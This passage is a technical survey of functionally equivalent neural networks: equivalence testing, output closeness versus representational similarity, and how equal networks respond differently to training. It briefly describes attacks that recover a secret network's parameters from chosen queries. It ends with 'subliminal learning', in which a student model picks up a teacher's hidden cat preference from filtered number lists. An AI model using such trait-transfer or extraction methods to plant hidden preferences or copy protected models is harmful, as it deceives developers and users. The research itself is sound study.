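The tester also needs parameters to run the check on. Bona-Pellissier and his co-authors consider an attacker who wants to copy a secret network and has found parameters that reproduce all its recorded outputs. The attacker can run the check on those parameters, but a pass doesn't prove that they are the secret network's. In 2022, the team knew of no algorithm that could fully recover a deep ReLU network from a finite sample.

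Attackers can do better by choosing each new input based on earlier outputs. Stock and Gribonval describe an algorithm by Rolnick and Kording that recovers a ReLU network's architecture and parameters this way, up to reordering and rescaling. Rolnick and Kording proved that it finishes for all but a negligible set of parameters. In a separate attack, Carlini and colleagues recovered parameters to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. These methods require many carefully chosen queries and very precise outputs, whereas an ordinary benchmark uses a fixed list of questions and often records only whether each answer was right.

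The function must be known precisely, because two functions can be almost equal while their parameters are far apart. For example, if the narrow spike built from three ReLU units has half-width h and slope 1/√h, its height is √h. With h = 0.0001, the spike is 0.01 high and has a slope of 100. As h shrinks, the function approaches zero everywhere, but its slope grows without limit, so at least some of the network's weights must too. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that this happens at any depth if the first hidden layer has at least three units, and with any nonlinear activation function in practical use.

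### Deciding whether two known networks are equivalent

Someone who has the weights of two ReLU networks can try to calculate whether the networks compute the same function, without inferring anything from outputs. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that the difficulty of this calculation depends sharply on the number of hidden layers.

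For networks with one hidden layer, the time needed to check whether two networks compute the same function grows only polynomially with their size. The method subtracts one network from the other and groups the hidden units that bend in the same place. For each group, it adds up the changes of slope that the units cause. In the difference between D and E, all four units bend at 0. D's units contribute 1 and 2, and E's contribute −1.5 and −1.5, for a total of zero. If every group adds up to zero, the difference has no bends, so it is a flat or sloping plane. The method then only has to check that the difference is zero at one more point than there are inputs. D and E have one input, so two points are enough.

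Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is *coNP-complete* for any fixed number of hidden layers, two or more. If the networks differ, there is a short proof, such as an input on which their outputs differ. But deciding whether such an input exists is as hard as deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for that problem, and most believe none exists.

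Stargalla and colleagues prove the hardness by turning a formula with n variables into a network with two hidden layers:

- Each input corresponds to a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- One part of the first layer lowers the total whenever an input isn't exactly 0 or 1.
- The rest of the layer lowers the total for each clause of the formula that the inputs fail to satisfy.
- The second layer adds a small constant, 1/(n + 1), and applies a ReLU.

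The network returns 1/(n + 1) at any assignment that satisfies the formula, and returns 0 everywhere if no assignment does. A method that could always tell whether this network is equivalent to one that returns 0 everywhere would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

If a formula with 50 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment, the network's output is nonzero on less than 10⁻⁸⁵ of the inputs between 0 and 1, so random testing would almost certainly miss that region. Knowing the weights doesn't provide a general shortcut for finding it.

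Because of this hardness, we should also expect some derivations in Zhang and Bölcskei's method to be extremely long. A short derivation would be a quick proof that two networks are equivalent, and most complexity theorists doubt that every equivalent pair has such a proof.

These are worst cases, because the networks in the hardness proof contain units that bend in exactly the same place, which generic parameters exclude. For generic bottleneck networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and her co-authors can decide equivalence in polynomial time. However, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) prove in *Property Testing of Computational Networks* that even with one hidden layer, if the inputs are limited to 0 and 1 and the network returns only yes or no, it is NP-hard to decide whether the answer is always no.

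### Reading only a few weights

Czumaj and Sohler make the problem easier by asking for an approximate answer. In their basic model, a network has one hidden layer, inputs of 0 or 1, and weights between −1 and 1. It returns 1 if its final sum is positive and 0 otherwise. They call a network *(ε, δ)-close* to the constant function 0 if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer can make it return 1 on at most a fraction δ of all inputs. Otherwise it is *(ε, δ)-far*.

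The test picks a random sample of inputs and hidden units, reads only the weights that connect them, and checks whether this small network, with a suitable bias added, ever returns 1. It accepts a network that always returns 0 and rejects one that is far from doing so, in each case with any probability below 1 that the tester chooses. The number of weights it reads depends on ε and the chosen probability but not on the size of the network. This number grows roughly as 1/ε⁶ and is in the millions or more when ε = 0.1, so the test is useful only for very large networks.

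Reading a network's weights can reveal things that testing its outputs would miss. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that their test correctly classifies as far from the constant 0, although someone trying random inputs would need exponentially many to see a single 1. For a network with 1,000 inputs, the theorem allows δ to be as small as about 10⁻²⁷.

If the test wrongly accepts a far network at most 5 per cent of the time, acceptance certifies that the network is close to the constant 0, which is a much weaker claim than that it always returns 0. Suppose all but one of a network's hidden units have outgoing weights of zero, and the remaining unit makes the network return 1 on a single secret input. Changing one weight would remove this behaviour, so a large network of this kind counts as close and the test may accept it. Closeness is also a loose standard in general, since Czumaj and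 Sohler prove that every network in the basic model is close either to the constant 0 or to the function that returns 1 when at least one input is 1.

The share δ also counts all inputs equally. For a network in actual use, it would instead have to reflect an unknown distribution of inputs. Czumaj and Sohler prove that the number of queries a test needs must then grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs, even for the constant function 0.

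## Nearly equal outputs with dissimilar internal representations

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities, even on the tested inputs, so a tester will usually find near equality at best. For many classifiers and language models, exact equality on all inputs would reveal a lot about the last hidden layer, but near equality can reveal much less, depending on how the tester measures closeness.

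### What exact equality would establish

Most language models compute their output in the same final step. The network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, the *embedding* f(x), which is its internal representation at the last hidden layer. Each possible output y, such as a word fragment or a class label, has its own list of M numbers, the *unembedding* g(y). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score called a *logit*, f(x)·g(y). The *softmax* rule turns the logits into probabilities:

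p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all outputs y′.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from an earlier theorem about models of this form, known as *linear identifiability*. Suppose two models with the same M give the same probabilities for every input and output, and one of them meets the *diversity condition*. This means that its embeddings, measured from the embedding of a reference input, include M linearly independent directions, and so do its unembeddings, measured from that of a reference output y₀. Then a single invertible matrix A gives f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x, where f′ is the other model's embedding. The proof is short:

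1. The logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), because the denominators cancel.
2. Both models give the same probabilities, so this quantity is the same in both.
3. Using M outputs with independent directions gives M linear equations, which we can solve for f(x). The solution multiplies f′(x) by a matrix that doesn't depend on x.
4. The embeddings f(x) extend in all M dimensions, so the matrix can't lose a dimension and must be invertible.

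An invertible linear map can rotate, stretch or shear a representation, but it can't bend a straight line or merge two points. If such a map relates two models' activations, and a weighted sum of one model's activations shows whether a sentence is true, some weighted sum of the other's does too.

The diversity condition requires more outputs than dimensions. Language models easily satisfy this. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word fragments and on the order of a thousand dimensions. But the theorem covers only the last hidden layer. The two models may have different architectures before that layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability at earlier layers as an open problem.

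### Almost the same probabilities, unrelated embeddings

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For one input it is Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p′(y)], where p and p′ are the first and second models' output probabilities, and we average this over inputs. It is zero only if the probabilities match. Each logarithm is weighted by p(y), so outputs to which the first model gives almost no probability hardly matter, even if the second model makes them thousands of times less likely still.

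The 2025 paper uses this to construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is as close to zero as we like, but where no linear map takes one model's embeddings to the other's. A small example has two dimensions and four labels. In the original model, the unembeddings all have length ρ and point at 0° for cat, 90° for dog, 180° for truck and 270° for ship. Each image's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of its correct label. The rearranged model swaps the dog and truck unembeddings and moves the embeddings of dog and truck images with them.

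No linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. The original model embeds truck images exactly opposite cat images, and any linear map must keep them opposite, but in the rearranged model they are at right angles.

Both models give the correct label the same probability. For a cat image, the correct label's logit is ρ in both, and the other three are 0, 0 and −ρ. The models differ only in whether dog or truck gets the −ρ. At ρ = 3, the correct label has a probability of 91 per cent, and the KL divergence between the two models' outputs is 0.13. At ρ = 10, the probability is 99.99 per cent and the divergence is 0.00045, although the embeddings are unchanged.

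The theorem still holds, because the two functions differ. A tester who can read the exact probabilities will see the difference at once: for a cat image, the original model gives dog a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the rearranged model gives it about 2 in a billion. A tester who sees only the most probable label will never find a difference. If the models sample their answers from the probabilities, the tester will need about 22,000 answers, on average, to see one that clearly favours one model over the other.

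Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair and measured the *mean canonical correlation*, which is the average correlation between the best-correlated directions in two representations. It equals 1 if one representation is an invertible linear map of the other. As the length of the unembeddings rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never rose above 0.001.

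The standard loss for these models is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p(correct label). If each input has one correct label, it follows that two models can both have a loss as close to zero as we like, and even the same loss, without a linear relation between their embeddings. In the example with ρ = 10, both have a loss of 0.00009. Further training to reduce the loss therefore need not bring their representations closer together. The construction proves only that such pairs exist; it does not show how often training produces them.

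### Distances that do constrain the representation

The same paper defines a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. For each label, it rescales the two models' log-probabilities to comparable units and measures how much their difference varies across inputs. It then does the same for each input across labels. The distance is the largest of these variations, apart from two lightly weighted terms that make it a proper distance. In the simulation, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished.

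If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings is at most 2Mε. The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler result. It shifts each model's logits to have a mean of zero, then measures the average squared difference between the two models' logits. If this distance is small compared with the variance of the logits in their least variable direction, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1. In the example with cats and trucks, the distance is 2ρ², so it rises from 18 to 200 while the KL divergence falls. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) also starts from equal output scores. It states that approximately equal scores imply an approximately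 linear relationship between the representations, with an error that depends on the final layer's weights.

A small KL divergence limits the logit distance if both models give every output a probability of at least τ. The squared distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible outputs, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 23,000. A tester who wants to infer a language model's last representation from its outputs therefore needs accurate probabilities even for very unlikely words, which ordinary benchmark answers don't provide.

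### Experiments with trained classifiers

To see whether training produces such differences, the 2025 team trained image classifiers with only two dimensions in the last hidden layer. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Images of the same class formed clusters. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

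This resembles the swap in the construction, but the outputs weren't nearly equal. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, and the stricter distance was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to apply. The pair shows that networks with nearly equal scores can have different representations, but it isn't a natural example of this for nearly equal probabilities. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, so networks of normal size may behave differently.

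In another experiment, wider networks did learn more similar representations. The team trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with more than 90 per cent accuracy. As width increased, the stricter distance also fell on average and varied less between pairs.

The 2026 paper tested the practical consequences with *distillation*, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The teachers classified images of birds, and a linear rule could predict attributes such as crest colour from their embeddings. Some students learned by reducing the KL divergence, and others the absolute differences between logits.

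| Network | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy of attribute read from embedding | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The two students would score about the same on a test of bird classes, although a linear rule could read the attributes well from only one of them. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL measure. On this dataset, the logit students also ended with a lower KL divergence from their teachers than the KL students, so poor optimisation may partly explain the KL students' weaker results.

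### Traces of training order

The networks in these experiments differed in their random choices or training objectives. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, instead varied the order of the training data. Pairs of small image networks started from identical weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same images in the same order.

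Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks had at least 97 per cent accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 reached this standard within 10,000 updates of the weights. To compare their representations, Mutlu used *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which works as follows:

1. Record a layer's activations for a set of test images and subtract each unit's average.
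2. Multiply the activations for every pair of images and add up the products. This gives a table of how similar the images are within that network.
3. Compare the two networks' tables. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The history score is 1 minus the average CKA at two hidden layers. The matched pairs had a mean score of 0.139 (95 per cent interval 0.127 to 0.153), and the networks in a pair disagreed on 3.06 per cent of the images. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates, so prolonged training on the same data had not removed the difference. The difference also appeared, with a score of 0.162, when both networks learned all ten digits throughout and only the order of upright and rotated images differed.

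The two networks in a pair computed clearly different functions. After 10,000 updates they disagreed on 2.74 per cent of images. Their average error rates were about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent, so the most they could have disagreed on was about 2.9 per cent. If these figures come from the same images, the networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

A score of 0.139 also doesn't imply that the representations encode different information. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling but not other linear maps. If a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, doubling one of them gives a score of 0.14, although the two versions are equivalent under linear identifiability. Mutlu's follow-up results are consistent with this. New linear classifiers trained on the two networks' activations performed almost equally well with 500 examples per digit, differing by an average of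 0.09 percentage points. With only 50, the difference was 0.58 points, so one representation made the digits slightly easier to learn.

Some of the 0.139 score may be ordinary variation between runs. To estimate how much, we would also need the score for two networks that have the same history but see the final images in a different order.

### Two algorithms for the same sums

Training can also produce networks that, like A and B, give the same answer to every possible input but compute it differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. A tester could try all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, but networks that answered every pair correctly still used different algorithms.

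Many networks trained on modular addition represent each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. In the *Clock* algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points in a way that adds their angles, and the total angle gives the answer. In the *Pizza* algorithm, it averages the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to find the line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily.

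On a 12-hour clock face, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both give 1. For both sums, the Clock algorithm gives the answer 1 a logit of 1. The Pizza algorithm gives it a logit equal to the distance from the centre to the midpoint between the two numbers, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3 but 0.97 for 6 and 7. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, and the algorithm can't determine which line it belongs to. The trained networks compensated by combining several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When the researchers left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent.

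These networks are functionally equivalent if only the answer counts as the output. If the tester can also read the logits, how they depend on the difference between the two numbers suggests which algorithm the network uses. In one Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

The architecture affected which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of *attention*, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions and can multiply inputs. Stronger attention favoured Clock over Pizza, though wider networks needed more of it before Clock became the more common result. Networks also found other solutions. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular representations, and the team left the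 rest mostly unexplained.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later disputed how different the two algorithms are, arguing that both implement an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together determine any number from 0 to 14. The paper finds that, despite their low-level differences, Clock and Pizza networks both contain groups of units that respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number. The combined responses of several groups identify the answer.

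The two accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. A claim that two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore needs to state the level. Clock and Pizza are the same at the level of remainders, but they differ at a finer level, where Pizza is less reliable than Clock for inputs at opposite points on a circle.

### Do capable models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such differences should shrink as models improve. They propose that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons:

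- Fewer representations are suitable for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation.
- The preference for simple functions narrows the choice further.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* mainly uses *mutual nearest neighbours* to compare models. For each input, this method finds the k inputs with the most similar representations in each model and calculates the share that the two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with each other. The paper also compares language models with vision models on 1,024 caption and image pairs from Wikipedia, giving the captions to the language models and the images to the vision models. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models.

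The highest score in that comparison was 0.16, with k = 10. On average, fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. The score is well above the chance level of 0.01, but the neighbours in one model would still be a poor guide to those in the other. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates weak alignment or strong alignment partly hidden by noise.

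Researchers have questioned what the trend means in several replies. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that wide networks can get high CKA scores by chance, and deep networks offer more layers to find a good match in. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which image went with which caption. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

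Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree in detail even on nearest neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the nearest-neighbour score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while agreement between models of the same kind remained stable. The vision-language score also remained stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the collection, so the models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. The paper also reports that the trend towards more agreement levels off for recent language models.

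Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a mean CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between untrained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their shared architecture. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

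Part of the disagreement comes from the measures:

| Measure | Gives a full score if | Main use here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | an invertible linear map connects the representations | both papers by Nielsen and colleagues |
| Linear CKA | they match after rotation and uniform scaling | Mutlu; *Convergence Without Understanding*; the global comparison by Gröger and colleagues |
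| Mutual nearest neighbours | every input has the same k neighbours in both | Huh and colleagues; Koepke and colleagues; the local comparison by Gröger and colleagues |

On the same centred activations, a full CKA score guarantees a full score on the other two measures, but a full score on either of them does not guarantee a full CKA score. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) extend this to a general ordering of measures by strength. They argue that Huh's team claimed agreement on all distances, the strongest criterion, but supported this claim with neighbour overlap, one of the weaker ones.

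Shi's team also questions both of the main replies. Enlarging the collection while keeping k fixed makes the neighbour test stricter, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction by Gröger and colleagues applies to the best match over all layers, and choosing the best match can itself remove a trend. When Shi's team instead compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the networks, the corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. The team therefore regards convergence on overall distances as an open question.

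## Equal functions that respond differently to change

Studies of convergence compare networks in their current state. But developers often keep training a model after testing it, and organisms keep mutating. Training changes a network's parameters and mutation changes an organism's representation, and the function changes only as a result. Two systems that compute the same function, and so give the same outputs now, can therefore respond differently to the same change.

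### Stored history in Valiant's model

The mutations available to an organism depend on its representation, not just its function, and one of Valiant's proofs exploits this. The proof concerns a stricter form of selection, in which each generation must adopt a variant that scores within the tolerance t of the best one available. Ordinary selection can imitate this through many small improvements, but there is an obstacle. After the first improvement, mutations would start from the new representation, and the rest of the original neighbourhood might be out of reach. Valiant therefore gives the organism a representation with three parts:

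- The *active part*, r_P, is the best variant found so far and alone determines behaviour.
- The *stored part*, r_M, is a copy of the original representation, and all mutations come from it.
- A counter records how many steps the search has taken.

Each improvement must raise the score by at least t/2. The total measured improvement almost certainly stays below 3, so 6/t steps are enough. The organism then copies the active part into the stored part and starts a new search.

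Suppose two organisms both compute x₁x₂, but each also has a stored part, in which a mutation can add, remove or swap one variable. If one organism stores x₁x₂, a single mutation can produce x₁x₂x₃. If the other stores x₁x₄, it needs two mutations to produce x₁x₂x₃, but only one to produce x₃x₄, which the first organism cannot reach in one mutation. The two organisms respond identically to every condition, and selection depends only on those responses, but the functions each can reach next depend on what it has stored. Valiant describes the construction as an illustration of "the power of storing history".

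### Circuits with the same function and different neighbours

Equivalent systems can have different neighbours even without a special store. For example, a logic circuit might have two inputs and three gates, where two gates each read both inputs and the third combines their outputs. Each gate is AND, OR or XOR (true if exactly one of its inputs is true), and a mutation changes one gate to another type, so every circuit has six possible mutations. Of the 27 circuits, six compute AND. The table shows four of them, and the other two are versions of these with the input gates swapped.

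| Input gates | Final gate | Mutations that keep the function | Other functions one mutation away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, AND | AND | 3 of 6 | always false |
| AND, OR | AND | 1 of 6 | OR, XOR, always false |
| AND, AND | OR | 1 of 6 | OR, always false |
| OR, XOR | XOR | 0 of 6 | OR, XOR, always false |

Half of the possible mutations to the circuit made only of AND gates leave its function unchanged, and the rest all produce the same new function. Replacing one of its input gates with OR also leaves the function unchanged, but single mutations can then produce three new functions. A series of single mutations can turn any of four of the six circuits into any other of the four without changing the function along the way. The circuit with two XOR gates and its mirror image are isolated, because every mutation changes what they compute.

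Biologists call such a connected set a *neutral network*. According to *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, for a system to be both robust and able to evolve, its neutral network must be highly connected and extend through a large fraction of all possible genotypes. If the network covered only a small fraction, a drifting population would encounter few new functions. Earlier studies had found connected networks in gene regulation and RNA folding. In *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007) argue that gene networks can become robust through changes to one interaction at a time.

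Robustness doesn't always have the same effect on later evolution. In the digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs, differences in robustness lasted for thousands of generations. In a simple environment, this was long enough for robust programs to benefit from being more evolvable. *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* reports a different pattern in evolved digital circuits. Circuits that evolved without component faults were very robust to mutation, and 95 per cent of genetic changes left their fitness the same. Those that evolved with faults had a larger share of beneficial mutations and performed better after the same number of generations. These circuits didn't all compute the same function, so the comparison is less exact than with the AND circuits.

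### Two weights with the same product

In a neural network, training takes the place of mutation, and networks that compute the same function can respond to it differently. One example is a model that computes a·b·x. A balanced version has weights a = 1 and b = 1, and a lopsided version has a = 10 and b = 0.1, so both return x for every input.

Suppose that we train the model on one input x with target y, using the loss ½(abx − y)². Let e = abx − y be the error. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηebx from a and ηeax from b. Multiplying the new weights gives

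new product = ab − ηex(a² + b²) + η²e²x²ab.

If η is small, the last term is negligible, and the product changes roughly in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 for the balanced model and 100.01 for the lopsided one. With x = 1, a target of 2 and η = 0.01, one step moves the balanced model's product from 1 to 1.0201 and the lopsided model's from 1 to 2.0002. With η = 0.1, the balanced model reaches 1.21, while the lopsided one overshoots the target and reaches 11.011.

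The same sum determines how sensitive the model is to noise in its weights. If we add independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight, the product varies by about 0.014 in the balanced model and 0.1 in the lopsided one. Among weights with a product of 1, the balanced pair has the smallest possible sum, so it is the least sensitive to noise and the slowest to learn.

Even equivalent networks with the same hidden activations, such as D and E, can respond differently. For positive inputs, the squares of all the weights add up to 7 in D and 7.81 in E, so E's slope changes about 12 per cent more in a small step.

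Some symmetries make no difference to training. If we reorder a layer's units, each unit's gradients move with it, so the original and reordered models still give the same outputs after training. When training does produce a difference, its size depends on the training method. Adam, a widely used method, initially moves every weight by about the same amount, so the lopsided model's product would change about 5 times as much as the balanced one's, compared with 50 times under plain gradient descent.

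Training can sometimes reach a function from one network but not from another that computes the same function at the start. The enlarged version of network C has a second hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero. Training on inputs above 1 can move that weight to −1, which turns the network into A. The original C has only one hidden unit, which is too few to compute A's function.

### Noise in the weights

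Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, extend the two-weight calculation to networks that compute W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and W₁x is the hidden layer. They consider all the weight settings that reach the lowest training error, and calculate how two kinds of noise affect the average loss:

- **Noise in the inputs** adds an amount proportional to the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁. Networks with the same function have the same product, so they suffer equally.
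- **Noise in the weights**, suitably scaled, adds an amount that grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. This depends on how the network divides the work between its layers. For the two-weight model and the input 1, it is a² + b².

Among networks with the same training outputs, those whose loss rises least when noise is added to their weights have hidden activations that the training data determine, up to rotation and reflection. The others can have almost any activations, and researchers even found weights that produce activations in the shape of an elephant. In this setting, a tester can therefore learn something about the internal representation by disturbing the weights and measuring only the outputs. If the loss rises by the smallest possible amount, the training data determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden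 layer.

Braun and colleagues also tested handwritten-digit recognition in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units. They rescaled units, added idle ones, or duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights. All three changes preserved the function exactly but made test accuracy fall faster when noise was added to the weights. Accuracy fell less in the networks with duplicated units than in the other two altered versions, because some of the noise averaged out.

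A fourth change altered the input weights only in directions that never occurred in the training images, such as pixels that are always blank. It made no difference under weight noise, but it did under input noise. The change preserved the outputs on the training images but not the whole function, so better-chosen inputs were enough to detect it.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks deliberately constructed to reach the same outputs in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a picture that shows its behaviour on the whole grid.

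One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The team converted it to a layered design, then trained a second network with the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent. The two networks' skulls look identical.

The team then varied single weights and redrew the pictures. In the bred network, varying some weights changed the height of the mouth or closed one eye, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. Symmetrical patterns appeared in early hidden layers of the bred network, but only at the output of the trained one. The bred skull's ancestors had been symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later features could build on that symmetry.

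Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single regularity, and *entangled* because changing one feature disturbs others. One weakness of the comparison is that the team judged the pictures by eye and selected the weight changes they displayed, although they published the full set. Another is that people had chosen the bred network's ancestors, perhaps partly because their offspring varied in appealing ways. The team tested random combinations of weights and found no support for the possible objection that the trained network has equally meaningful controls spread over many weights.

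*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested how a network's representation affects later learning. Over 20 cycles of fine-tuning, conventionally trained networks consistently forgot much faster than networks with more organised representations. If the representation is responsible, conventional networks should forget less when the new task suits them. One such task is rescaling the whole output, which they can do by scaling their final weights, and they did forget much less on it. However, the fine-tuning inputs for this task also covered the centre of the picture instead of only one side, which may account for some of the improvement.

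For language models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have a single procedure for counting, or may still have separate procedures that cover more cases.

### What a model learns from a little new data

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model that predicts sequences has picked up the structure behind them, such as the laws that govern planetary orbits. They train the model briefly on a small artificial task that depends only on that structure, then see how it extrapolates to other inputs, and repeat this with many tasks.

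In the simplest case, an agent moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right" end in the same place. For each task, Vafa's team gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model on a few labelled sequences. If the model extrapolates by position, it should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. The team scored these two tendencies separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model.

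| Model | Same state, same prediction | Different states, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five positions | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, five positions | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pre-training, Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Before the extra training, the top prediction of both five-position models was always a legal move, so a test of legal moves would have given them equal scores. But the LSTM extrapolated by position much more consistently. In the board game Othello, pre-training on millions of games made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at separating different ones. The pre-trained models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, which is enough to predict a legal move.

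The team also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new sequences, but it did badly when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. A program that searched for formulas to describe its force predictions found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law every time.

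The original transformer may still have encoded those quantities, because brief training may not use all the information a model contains. For example, the balanced two-weight model barely moves in one step, although a larger learning rate would move it further. Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which turns a dataset into predictions. Their test directly measures how a model does this, and its scores correlated strongly with how well models learned new facts about the Othello board. The test is weaker evidence about what a model encodes before the extra training.

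### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training can also affect behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
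2. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Train a "student" model on the remaining answers, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a version of this with the model Qwen2.5-7B. The student chose the cat in 91.1 per cent of answers, up from 3.1 per cent before training. A student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers chose it in 2.9 per cent.

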